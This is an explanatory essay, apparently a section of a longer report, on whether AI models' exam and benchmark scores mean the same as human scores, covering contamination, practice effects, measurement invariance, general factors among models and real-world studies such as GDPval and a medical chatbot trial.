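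In a more realistic test published in 2024, Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading invented 33 psychology students and used GPT-4 to write their answers to the university's online take-home exams. The exams consisted of short answers and essays from all three years of the degree. The regular markers, who did not know about the experiment, raised no concerns about 94% of the submissions. On average, GPT-4's marks were about half a grade higher than those of real students. Real students did better only in a final-year module, where the questions called for more abstract reasoning.

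Because the markers believed they were reading students' work, they had no reason to be stricter or more lenient with GPT-4. But the experiment covered only work that students do at home and left out laboratory sessions, presentations and the dissertation. The American engineering course in which ChatGPT earned a B was broader, since it included programming assignments and projects. All these studies used models that OpenAI has since replaced several times. The improvement in written mathematics at the University of Tokyo suggests that current models would do considerably better on the same work.

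### Expert exams written for machines

As models began to pass exams written for people, researchers wrote harder ones for machines. These benchmarks usually have short answers, so that software can mark thousands of them cheaply.

MMLU, which Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from primary-school mathematics to professional law. Many come from practice papers for real exams. GPT-3, the strongest language model at the time, got 44%. The designers estimated that experts, each working in their own field, would get about 90%, a level the best models reached in 2024. Further gains are hard to interpret because a later check found errors in roughly 6.5% of the questions, including mistakes in the answer key.

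GPQA, from 2023, is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, intended to be impossible to answer by searching the web. Specialists who had a doctorate or were working towards one wrote the questions. Other specialists in the same field got 65% right. Highly educated people from other fields got 34%, even though they could use the web and spent more than half an hour on each question. GPT-4 scored 39%, slightly above the people from other fields.

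Developers now mostly report results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 questions on which the specialists agreed and most of the non-specialists failed. OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 93.2%, missing about 13 questions, and that GPT-5.2 Thinking, the model that took the University of Tokyo's exams, scored 92.4%. Later models have almost no room to improve on these scores.

Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, was meant to be the last exam of this kind that researchers would need. About a thousand specialists contributed to its 2,500 questions, which range from translating ancient inscriptions to advanced mathematics. The organisers tested proposed questions on leading models and rejected any that the models could answer. At release, the best models scored below 10%.

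That low starting score was partly a result of how the questions were selected. Removing every question that a group of models can answer leaves a test that those models fail, however capable they are. The rise since then is more informative, because newer models weren't used to select the questions. By the end of 2025, the best models were answering more than a third of the questions without using the web or running code. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are several generations newer and very probably score much higher.

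Humanity's Last Exam also has no human baseline, and a useful one would be hard to produce. Nobody is an expert in all its subjects, so almost any individual would score far below current models. A team with one specialist for each subject might do much better, but that would compare one machine with a hundred people.

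## Questions seen in training and practice aimed at the test

A model's exam score can rise without its general ability improving. One cause is contamination, which means that the model's training data contains test questions or close copies of them. The model can then recall answers it could not have worked out. Another cause is practice. If developers train a model on thousands of questions in the exam's format, it may get better at that kind of question and little else.

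Contamination can happen by accident, because language models learn from text collected from the web, which includes published benchmark files as well as blog posts and teaching materials that work through the questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) adds that developers may use question sets that resemble a benchmark when they teach a model to follow instructions, and that some include test questions on purpose to get a higher score.

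### Looking for copied questions

The most direct check is to search the training data for the text of the test. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words when it tested GPT-3 and 50 characters when it tested GPT-4. This finds exact copies but misses rewordings. In one question from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, James writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the solver must work out how many pages he writes in a year. A worksheet in which Ana posts three pages to each of her two cousins every Monday and Friday needs the same calculation, 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624, but shares no long run of words with the GSM8K question.

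Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much these searches miss. They studied Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data, and searched that data for examples so similar to a test question that learning to solve one would be enough to solve the other. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks, and for 76% of those in a harder programming benchmark. None of the standard filters removed more than 6.5% of these near copies. Some matches are harmless. For example, one MBPP task is to flatten a nested list, which many programming students have also done. But the training data also contained exact copies of about half of a logic-puzzle benchmark, an error the Olmo team has since fixed.

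Most companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot search it. They can instead test whether a model is able to complete a question it has only partly seen:

1. Cut each question off after, say, 60% of its text.
2. Ask the model to continue. The instruction in *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023) names the benchmark and asks for the rest exactly as it appeared there.
3. Count how often the continuation matches the original word for word.
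4. Repeat the test with another model and with newer questions, because some endings are easy to guess.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, ran this test on two small models from 2024, without the special instruction:

| Source of the questions | Completed by Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Completed by Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (widely used benchmark) | 54.6% | 3.8% |
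| AIME 2024 (American school competition) | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems without seeing how they ended. In one case, a related model received only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It supplied the rest of the question, which asks when 2^24 is a perfect *n*th power, and correctly answered 7, though the opening words don't give enough information to work out the answer.

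A high completion rate is strong evidence that a model has seen the questions. A low rate does not rule out exposure, because a model can learn from a question without being able to recite it. The test also does not measure how much exposure raised the score, since a model may remember a question that it could have solved anyway.

### Comparing old questions with new ones

To estimate how much seeing the questions beforehand raised a model's score, researchers can write new questions of the same kind and compare the results. Suppose a model gets 90% of the old questions right and 82% of the new ones. If the two sets are equally difficult, the model would have scored about 82% on the old questions had it never seen them, so memory of those questions can account for at most 8 of its 90 points.

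The model may still have memorized far more than 8% of the questions. If it can solve 82% of them without memorization, memorizing a question raises its score only when that question is among the other 18%. A model that had memorized a random 44% of the old questions would gain 0.44 × 18, or about 8 points.

The estimate assumes that both sets of questions are equally difficult. If the new questions are three points harder, memory accounts for only five points, and if they are three points easier, it accounts for eleven. With a thousand questions in each set, chance could also easily produce a gap of two or three points.

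*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduces GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems modelled on GSM8K and meant to be equally difficult. People wrote all the problems, matching the number of steps and the size of the answers in GSM8K. Other people, asked to pick out the one new problem in a group of five, succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

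The worst models scored 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lost little or nothing. Even Phi-2, a small model that lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems. Contamination had inflated the weaker models' scores, but they had still learned some arithmetic. Leading models have since solved much harder problems, and ChatGPT got full marks on the University of Tokyo's 2026 mathematics exam.

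The assumption that reworded questions are as hard as the originals can be badly wrong. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared original and reworded questions from four benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, models that had not trained on the test scored about 21 points lower on the reworded questions, because the rewording had made them harder. That gap could have been mistaken for evidence of heavy contamination. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtracted the gap for an uncontaminated model from the gap for each model they studied. After this correction, training on the actual test questions raised scores by an average of 18.7 points, while training only on the benchmarks' official practice questions had no clear effect.

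Xiao and Cheng also ranked 47 public models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, on the original questions and again on the reworded ones. No model moved by more than three places. This is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but much less so for someone comparing them with people, because the method cannot detect a score increase that all models share. If contamination raises every model's score by five points, the ranking stays the same, but every model moves five points closer to the human baseline or further above it.

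*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, using human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty between the two papers. Many models did better on the 2024 paper than this comparison predicted, often by 10% to 20%, and one did so by about 40%. The discrepancy was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent competition whose problems are less likely to be in training data. The method assumes that whatever makes a paper harder for people makes it harder for models to the same degree.

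Rewording a question does not always remove the benefit of having seen it. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) made tasks with four options whose right answer nobody could work out, then trained one copy of a model on the answers to half of the tasks and another copy on the rest. Each copy scored about 25%, the same as guessing, on tasks whose answers it had not seen. Seeing the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, and almost all of the gain remained when Singh reworded the tasks. New questions, like those in GSM1k, are therefore a better control than reworded old ones.

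Scores also depend on how many times the test appears in the training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes dozens of models trained on data containing different numbers of copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, and larger models benefited more.

### Practice on the same kind of question

Testing a model on new questions can miss an unearned gain if those questions follow the same pattern as the ones it trained on. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning questions about stories. Its accuracy rose from 66% to about 87%, and it did just as well on the half it had not trained on. Its score on a different set of detective puzzles stayed at 28%, but this is weak evidence that the gain did not carry over, because guessing would give about 24% and the puzzles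 may have been too hard for it. When they mixed variants of the questions into the training data at a rate they considered realistic, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained without the variants.

Practice aimed at one test sometimes teaches a broader skill. For example, training Olmo 3 on variants of MBPP's programming tasks also raised its score on another programming benchmark from 55% to 67%.

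In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tried to measure how much of the apparent progress in AI came from practice. They compared 56 models from before and after November 2023, around the time developers began to report adding exam-like material to training. With the same computing power, the newer models scored 7 points higher on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra practice, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark.

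On two other benchmarks, the newer models had no clear lead when the researchers scored each possible answer by how likely the model was to write it. The newer models led when the researchers listed the same answers as options and asked the model to choose one. Memory of the test questions would not easily explain this difference, because the questions were the same in both cases. The newer models had probably become better at multiple choice.

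Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider such training malpractice. Some older models scored no better than chance before the extra practice and then improved by more than ten points, which suggests they already had some of the knowledge but could not use it in that format. For these models, the higher score may have been the more accurate one. Practice makes a score misleading when people mistake skill at one format for a broader ability.

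Developers can also fit a model to a test without training it on similar questions. Bean and colleagues point out that researchers keep the techniques that raise scores on a popular benchmark and drop the others, so the remaining techniques gradually come to suit that benchmark in particular.

### New exams and secret exams

Testing a model on an exam just after its release is a strong control against questions seen in training, because the model's training ended before the questions existed. The 2026 Tokyo results have this advantage over scores on old papers. Balunovic and colleagues test models within hours or days of a competition, and mark on their leaderboard any model released after the competition. The model must also have no web access, since it could otherwise look up posted solutions.

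New exams can contain old questions. Eight of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 were already online in a similar form, although most of these were easier problems. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) also concludes from earlier research that a recent publication date alone does not guarantee that a test's questions are absent from training data.

A new exam controls for practice much less well than for questions seen in training, because each year's exam resembles the last. If a mathematics paper has asked for the volume of a rotated shape every year for thirty years, this year's question will require the same method for a new shape. A model that has learned the method from thousands of worked solutions can earn full marks without having seen the question. Its result is good evidence that it can solve such problems, but little evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar kind.

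Some researchers keep an exam secret instead. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) tested models on 1,003 unpublished university-entrance questions from Spain and on the public MMLU. They replaced the correct option in each suitable question with "none of the other answers", so a model could no longer succeed by recognising the right answer. Models lost an average of 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the secret exam. The larger loss on MMLU may indicate contamination, though the two exams also differ in subjects and difficulty.

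Models lost marks on the secret exam when "none of the others" replaced the correct answer, and copied questions cannot explain that loss. The researchers suggest that models learned from ordinary tests that this option is rarely correct, which would be a side effect of practice. On the English version of MMLU, the same change cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 66% to 9%, well below what guessing would achieve. But the change also makes the questions harder for people, who have to rule out every other option, so not all of the loss is evidence of memorisation. OpenAI's o3-mini, a newer model that reasons before answering, fell only from 89% to 65%, and current models would probably lose less.

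When organisers keep a test secret, outsiders cannot check the questions or the marking, and the organisers may give only some companies access. Testing a commercial model also means sending it the questions, which the company could keep. Zhang and colleagues held back a few GSM1k problems in case the rest leaked this way.

### Human candidates practise too

Students also work through past papers, often for years and with paid tutors, and nobody disqualifies them for it. This is a good reply to the objection that practice makes a machine's pass worthless. If the claim is only that ChatGPT would have won a place at the University of Tokyo, its practice doesn't undermine that claim, because the human applicants had prepared for the same exam. Contamination is different, because a student who had seen the actual paper in advance would be disqualified, and a model's score should not count in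 that case either.

Comparing a model's mark with a student's is less informative when people use the mark to judge abilities outside the exam. A student who does two past papers a week for three years completes about 300, and has little time to do the same for law, medicine and physics. To do well with that much practice, a student usually has to understand the subject and learn quickly, so a high mark is evidence of both. A model can train on far more worked examples, in every subject at once, and may reach the same mark without being a quick learner. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that test designers work out what a score means by studying people, so the meaning may not carry over to a machine.

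Spiesberger and colleagues consider the more basic objection that if developers can train a model on every common task, it may hardly matter in practice whether the model can do anything else. Other abilities may add little to a model's usefulness, but AGI also has to cope with tasks for which no practice material exists. Examiners could test for this ability by inventing a subject, such as the grammar of a made-up language, giving students and models the same short textbook, and setting both an exam on it.

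## Whether an exam score means the same for a machine as for a person

Examiners usually want to know about much more than the questions on the paper. A medical school cannot ask applicants everything about biology, but an applicant who answers 90 out of 100 well-chosen questions correctly can probably answer most others too. That applicant will probably learn new biology faster than one who answers 50. Both inferences depend on how abilities vary from one person to another, and abilities may vary differently among machines.

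The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at number puzzles. Later researchers found the same pattern in many populations and sets of tests, as Krakauer recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). They summarise it with a general factor, the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between people. This factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in their scores, and it also predicts how well people do at work and in education.

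Psychologists disagree about why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Some think that a single capacity, such as the speed at which the brain works, affects performance on every test. Others think that each test uses many small skills and that any two tests share some of them. Examiners can leave the question open, because an exam works as long as the correlations between scores hold among the people who take it.

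### The one-factor model

The simplest mathematical version of this idea treats a score as the sum of three parts:

score = starting value + loading × ability + error

or, in symbols, *X* = α + λξ + ε. Nobody can observe the ability ξ directly. The loading λ is the amount by which the expected score rises when ability rises by one unit, and the starting value α is the expected score of someone with zero ability. The error ε covers everything else, such as a lucky guess or a bad night's sleep. A question with a high loading separates strong candidates from weak ones, while one with a loading near zero reveals almost nothing about ability. Errors partly cancel out over many questions, so long exams are more reliable than short ones.

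Psychologists estimate the loadings from a sample of people's answers, and the results apply to people like those in the sample. Suppose a school gives a mathematics test full of word problems to native speakers and to pupils still learning the language. A learner who is as good at mathematics as a native speaker will score lower, because some of the marks depend on reading.

The test in this example lacks measurement invariance, the condition that a given score reflects the same underlying ability in every group tested. Sühr and colleagues give a formal definition from 1993:

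*F*(*X* | ξ, *g*) = *F*(*X* | ξ)

Here *F* is the distribution of scores and *g* is the group a person belongs to. The equation means that once a person's ability is known, knowing their group does not help predict their score. Groups can still have different average scores if their abilities differ.

An invented example shows what can go wrong without it. Suppose that ability runs from 0 to 10, that errors cancel out, and that an exam follows these equations:

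- for people, score = 10 + 8 × ability
- for machines, score = 70 + 2 × ability

The machines start with higher scores because they have memorized many of the facts, regardless of their ability. Their scores also rise less with ability (a lower loading) because they already have most of the marks.

| Ability | Person's score | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34 | 76 |
| 6 | 58 | 82 |
| 9 | 82 | 88 |

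When a person and a machine both score 82, the person's ability is 9 and the machine's is 6. A machine with an ability of 3 scores higher than a person with an ability of 8, who scores 74. An examiner who knew only the equation for people would overestimate the ability of every machine in the table and could not detect the mistake from the scores alone.

The human equation can also give too low an estimate, as it would for the older models that scored no better than chance until they had practised multiple choice.

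Researchers check for invariance by estimating the equation separately for each group and comparing the results. If the loadings match but the starting values differ, an extra eight marks means the same gain in ability in both groups, but equal scores do not mean equal ability. In the example above, both the loadings and the starting values differ.

### A personality question for GPT-4

Sühr and colleagues carried out such a check with a personality questionnaire instead of an exam. One statement, "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", is meant to measure open-mindedness, and people rate how strongly they agree with it. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on that trait was 0.60, so open-mindedness accounted for 0.60², or 36%, of the variance in the answers. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the whole questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted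 for only about 6%.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the 100 sets of answers came from one model whose replies vary randomly. The experiment is closer to testing one person 100 times than to testing 100 people, and one person's answers on different days might not show the usual loadings either. GPT-4 never varied its answer on 18 of the 60 statements, so the researchers had to leave those out. They acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable. The result still shows that nobody can assume a questionnaire works on a machine just because it works on people.

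The argument about averages is more convincing. On a scale from 1 to 5, people's average scores for the five personality traits all fall between 2.89 and 3.66, fairly close to the middle. Questionnaires include statements with opposite meanings, such as "is talkative" and "tends to be quiet", and reverse the scoring of the second. A program that answers "agree" to everything gets 4 for the first and 2 for the second, an average of 3. This is close to a typical person's score, even though the program ignored the content of both statements.

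A machine that gave the same answer to every question would not pass an exam, since exam questions have right answers. But a machine can still get a score like a person's through a process that has little to do with the trait the exam is meant to measure.

### A short program that passed IQ tests

A program that Sanghi and Dowe described in 2003 scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. According to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012), it was a third-year undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester. It consisted of about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words.

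The project relied on most IQ questions coming in a few formats. For number series, the program tried a few rules in turn. It could continue 3, 5, 9, 17, 33, where each number is double the previous one minus one, and 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, where each number is the sum of the previous two plus two. It used the word list to find beginnings or endings that completed two or more words. It could not attempt other formats, such as finding the odd one out, so its makers gave it the score expected from random guessing on those questions.

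Dowe and Hernández-Orallo were replying to the psychologist Douglas Detterman. After Watson won *Jeopardy!* in 2011, Detterman challenged AI researchers to let psychologists test their machines with a specially designed set of intelligence tests. The challenge had an easier level, where programmers would know the types of test in advance, and a harder level, where they would not. Detterman said that only a machine that passed the harder level could be called truly intelligent.

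The reply agreed that intelligence tests were a better measure than chess or quiz shows. But the student program had already passed IQ tests it had not seen. Psychologists could easily find questions it would fail, and programmers could then improve it. If the psychologists kept choosing whatever questions the latest programs failed, the test would measure the difference between people and current programs, and would have no particular connection with intelligence.

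The reply also explained why a task's loading on people's general factor is a poor guide to how much general ability a machine needs for it. Completing a number series has a high loading, yet a 960-line program could do it. Reading distorted letters presumably has a very low loading, since people do it almost without thinking, but it was hard for programs of the time.

An IQ score also compares a person with the rest of a population. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo found no equivalent for machines and called the idea of an average machine "ridiculous". Anyone can write a program that fails the easy questions and answers the hard ones, so the difficulty of a question depends on which programs take the test.

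Hernández-Orallo had earlier tried to avoid this problem with the C-test, which measured the difficulty of a letter or number series by the length of the shortest program that could generate it, so no sample of test-takers was needed. People's results on the C-test correlated strongly with their results on IQ tests. But the precise definition of difficulty did not make the test hard for a narrow program, since the student program scored slightly better than people.

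The program shows that loadings measured in people need not apply to every machine that gets the same score. It is weaker evidence about today's general-purpose models, because nobody wrote rules for each type of question into them. Researchers can test whether an exam works on these models by checking whether models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others, as Spearman found in people.

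### A general factor among models

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Krakauer collected the scores of 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Many scores were missing, but every pair of benchmarks with enough scores to compare was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. Nineteen models had complete results on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. The general factor accounted for 90% of the variance in those results, far more than it does in people.

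Progress over time explains some of this. In a school with children of all ages, taller children know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age. Similarly, recent models do better than old ones at almost everything. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, the general factor still accounted for 77%. A larger study by Ilić and Gignac, with 591 models, found 66%. They described the common factor as achievement instead of intelligence because the benchmarks mostly tested acquired knowledge and skills.

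Another possible explanation is size. Larger models, trained with more computing power, do better on most tests, so the general factor might only be a complicated measure of size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested this with 4,395 models and 19 kinds of task, from detecting sarcasm to keeping track of objects as people swap them. The correlation between tasks averaged 0.64. It was still 0.48 after Kearns adjusted for the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training, so size explains only part of the pattern.

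Kearns also found that the general factor depends on how researchers treat the scores. With ordinary percentages, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. But percentages compress differences near the top of the scale, since a model that scores 95% can gain only five points. Kearns stretched the scale at both ends to correct for this, and also allowed for lucky guesses. Two factors of similar size, accounting for 41% and 36%, and a smaller third then replaced the single factor.

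The thesis interprets the original factor largely as a stand-in for model size. But in its own results, almost the same split appeared in a version that stretched the scores but ignored size, which suggests that the choice of scale caused the change. An apparently dominant general factor can therefore result partly from how test scores are reported.

Another of Kearns' experiments gives better support for exams. It tested directly whether results on some tasks can stand in for results on others:

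1. Leave out one of the 19 tasks.
2. Estimate each model's abilities from the other 18.
3. Learn how these abilities relate to the missing task from the weakest 80% of models on that task.
4. Predict the scores of the best 20%.

The estimated abilities predicted results more accurately than model size did on all 19 tasks, with an average squared error about a third as large. (Kearns' method also did slightly better than an existing way of estimating abilities, but that difference could easily have been chance.) So results on some tasks do carry information about others that size alone does not, although all the tasks were multiple-choice questions from the same benchmark.

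The general factor may be weakening as developers build more specialised models. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found it accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards. By then developers had introduced models that reason at length before answering, and these did especially well in mathematics. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, and 64% is still slightly above the usual range for people.

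These studies support comparisons between models better than between a model and a person, because the general factor among models could combine abilities quite differently from the one among people. A person who gets full marks in mathematics can almost always remember a conversation from yesterday, so there is no need for a mathematics exam to test this. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but could not remember a conversation from the day before.

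Even comparisons between models need care. Sühr and colleagues note that the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU has 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law. Extra training in law can therefore raise a model's average score much more than extra training in chemistry, but the larger gain would not show that the model had become more generally intelligent. They also warn against validating a new intelligence benchmark only by showing that it correlates with old ones, because all of them might be measuring something else, such as the computing power used in training.

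### How often researchers check what a benchmark measures

The review by Bean and colleagues shows that researchers rarely collect evidence that would settle these questions. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, three covered from 2018 to 2024 and three from 2020 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model helped select 522 of those for closer reading. Twenty-nine experts read the 522 and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one.

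About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was supposed to measure, but nearly half of these definitions were contested. For 61% of the benchmarks, the designers described the ability as a combination of several others, so two models could reach the same total score through different strengths. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a plain request. Only 17% selected any of their questions at random from a defined range of tasks, which is the simplest way to make a small sample represent the whole range. And 31% compared the results with a more realistic setting.

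The percentages are approximate because two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). The sample also includes only conference papers, not the tests that companies run privately. Still, a moderate error in these figures would not change the conclusion that most benchmarks lack evidence about how their scores relate to realistic work.

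One problem with reusing human exams is that they are unlikely to ask the same question in several wordings, since a student who understands one version will usually understand the others. But small changes in wording can alter a language model's answer, so Bean and colleagues recommend testing such variations.

### Giving machines a full set of human tests

If strength in one ability does not guarantee strength in another, researchers can test each one separately. This is the approach of Hendrycks and colleagues, whose ten scores show where each model is strong or weak:

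| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Reading comprehension is part of the reading and writing score and contributes only three of the 100 total points. GPT-4 got two of them, losing the third partly because it could not take in long documents. It also scored zero on letter recognition, which includes questions such as which letter is missing from "do_r", because language models process text in chunks that are often longer than a letter. GPT-5 had overcome both problems.

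This method makes fewer assumptions than an ordinary exam. It does not infer a machine's memory from its mathematics score, so it can detect a combination of strengths and weaknesses that rarely occurs in people. It also gives much less weight to written knowledge than most benchmarks do.

But the question of invariance still applies to each of the ten scores. Psychologists identified these abilities by studying which test results go together in people, and machines' results might fall into different categories. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe how a strength can hide a weakness. A model without long-term memory can reread a long record of earlier conversations, and a model that recalls facts unreliably can search the web. Both can look like good memory. However, rereading takes a lot of computation and fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience.

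The total also depends on the weights. Giving every ability ten points is simple and rewards breadth, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable. They warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia that the total would not show, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, rates this one highly for using well-tested measures and for specifying which people it compares machines to. It finds one ambiguity, which is whether a system must act on its own initiative or may wait for instructions. A model that does excellent work only when prompted could fully meet the definition on one reading but not the other.

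Hendrycks and colleagues list totals on their website only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, both much older than today's leading models. In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a similar system, which also divides general intelligence into ten faculties and would compare how machines and people perform on each. Many of the necessary tests did not exist yet, and Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to build them.

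### What exam scores predict outside the exam

Someone who wants to use a model may care whether its score predicts how well it will do real work, but not whether the score reflects the same ability as a person's. Criterion validity is the degree to which a test score predicts performance that matters outside the test. A test can have criterion validity without measurement invariance, but researchers then have to show separately that scores predict performance for machines, because they can't rely on evidence from people.

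*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) follows the steps from a high benchmark score to a law firm's decision to use AI. The benchmark tests a language model, but the firm buys a product that combines the model with a document search. Lawyers then check what the product writes, and clients are affected by what the lawyers miss. Each step concerns something different, so evidence about one need not apply to the next.

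Suppose one study shows that a model can answer legal questions when the relevant law is printed next to them, and another shows that lawyers at a certain firm catch most errors in AI-written memos. Both may be right, but together they aren't evidence that the firm's memos will be reliable. The first study did not test whether the model could find the relevant law, and the lawyers in the second may have been checking a different product on easier cases. Reynolds recommends checking whether two such studies match in system, cases, working conditions, outcome measured and time period before combining their results.

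A model's high score on a legal exam also has several possible explanations. The model might be good at legal reasoning in general, only at questions that supply the necessary text, or only at questions that resemble familiar ones. It would get the same marks on the exam in each case, but its results would differ if a lawyer asked it for a memo on a recent change in the law. More exam questions of the same kind would not help to choose between these explanations.

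Actual use has revealed failures that exams did not predict. Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations, meaning invented facts or sources, because the tools looked up real documents. Reynolds cites a 2025 evaluation that found hallucinations in more than 17% of the tools' answers. Sühr and colleagues describe three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming punished for citing cases that an AI had made up. GPT-4 had passed the bar exam by then, but that exam does not require candidates to submit a list of genuine cases to a court.

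Medicine provides a more direct comparison, because researchers have tested the same models with and without ordinary users. In a randomised experiment first released in 2025, Andrew Bean and other researchers at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them to decide what might be wrong and how urgently to seek help. Some participants used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

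| | Models given the full description | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. Scores on medical licensing exam questions did not predict these failures, and neither did conversations in which another language model played the patient.

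The models had the medical knowledge, and in most conversations they mentioned a relevant condition. Much of the trouble came from communication. An exam question gives all the important facts because an examiner who knows the answer has selected them. A patient may mention a bad headache but not that it began within seconds, unaware that this detail suggests bleeding in the brain. Participants also had to pick the right suggestion from several that the chatbot offered.

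A medical student with excellent exam results might have had the same difficulty. But medical students also spend years learning to question patients under supervision, and a doctor's licence reflects that training as well as the exam marks. When a chatbot passes only the written part, people may assume it has the other skills too. The three chatbots date from 2024. Newer models have more medical knowledge and can generate better questions, which should help, but only another experiment with real users would show how much.

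OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests models on samples of paid work from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work. Other professionals compared a model's result with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. They judged GPT-5's work to be at least as good as the expert's in 38.8% of comparisons. The figure was 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, the model that outscored every applicant to the University of Tokyo.

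The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, produced much lower results. Its 240 projects came from freelancers who had already done them for pay, and included animation, architectural drawings and video games. A project counted as completed if a reasonable client would accept the work. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects, and the best system tested, an agent called Manus, completed 2.5%.

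GPT-5's mathematics and reading scores were the same in both cases, so they cannot explain why it did so much better on GDPval than on the freelance projects. Its vision score, only four points out of ten, is more helpful. Many of the freelance projects depend on judging images, sound or three-dimensional shapes, whereas GDPval tasks mostly require documents, spreadsheets and presentations. The freelance projects were also longer, averaging nearly 29 hours of human work, and a single damaged or missing file could make the whole delivery useless.

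Each freelancer worked in their own field, and hardly anyone could animate a film, design a house and program a game to a professional standard. A fairer human baseline would be one educated adult attempting all 240 projects. That person would also fail most of them, so the low figure does not show that GPT-5 was less capable than a typical person. Both sets of results are about a year old, and current models can work on their own for much longer and very probably complete many more of the projects.

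Exam scores are still somewhat useful for choosing between models. GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5 on both expert science questions and GDPval's tasks. But two models are too few to estimate how many more tasks a model can do for each extra mark. An exam also can't rank models once several of them get nearly full marks. An employer would learn more by giving each model a few recent tasks from the firm and having the people who normally check such work mark the results.

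## What makes a test a CAPTCHA

To keep programs out, a website needs questions that everyone can answer but programs cannot. Examiners leave such questions out because everyone can answer them. This method of keeping programs out depends on the human–machine gap, the difference between the success rates of people and of the best current programs on the same task.

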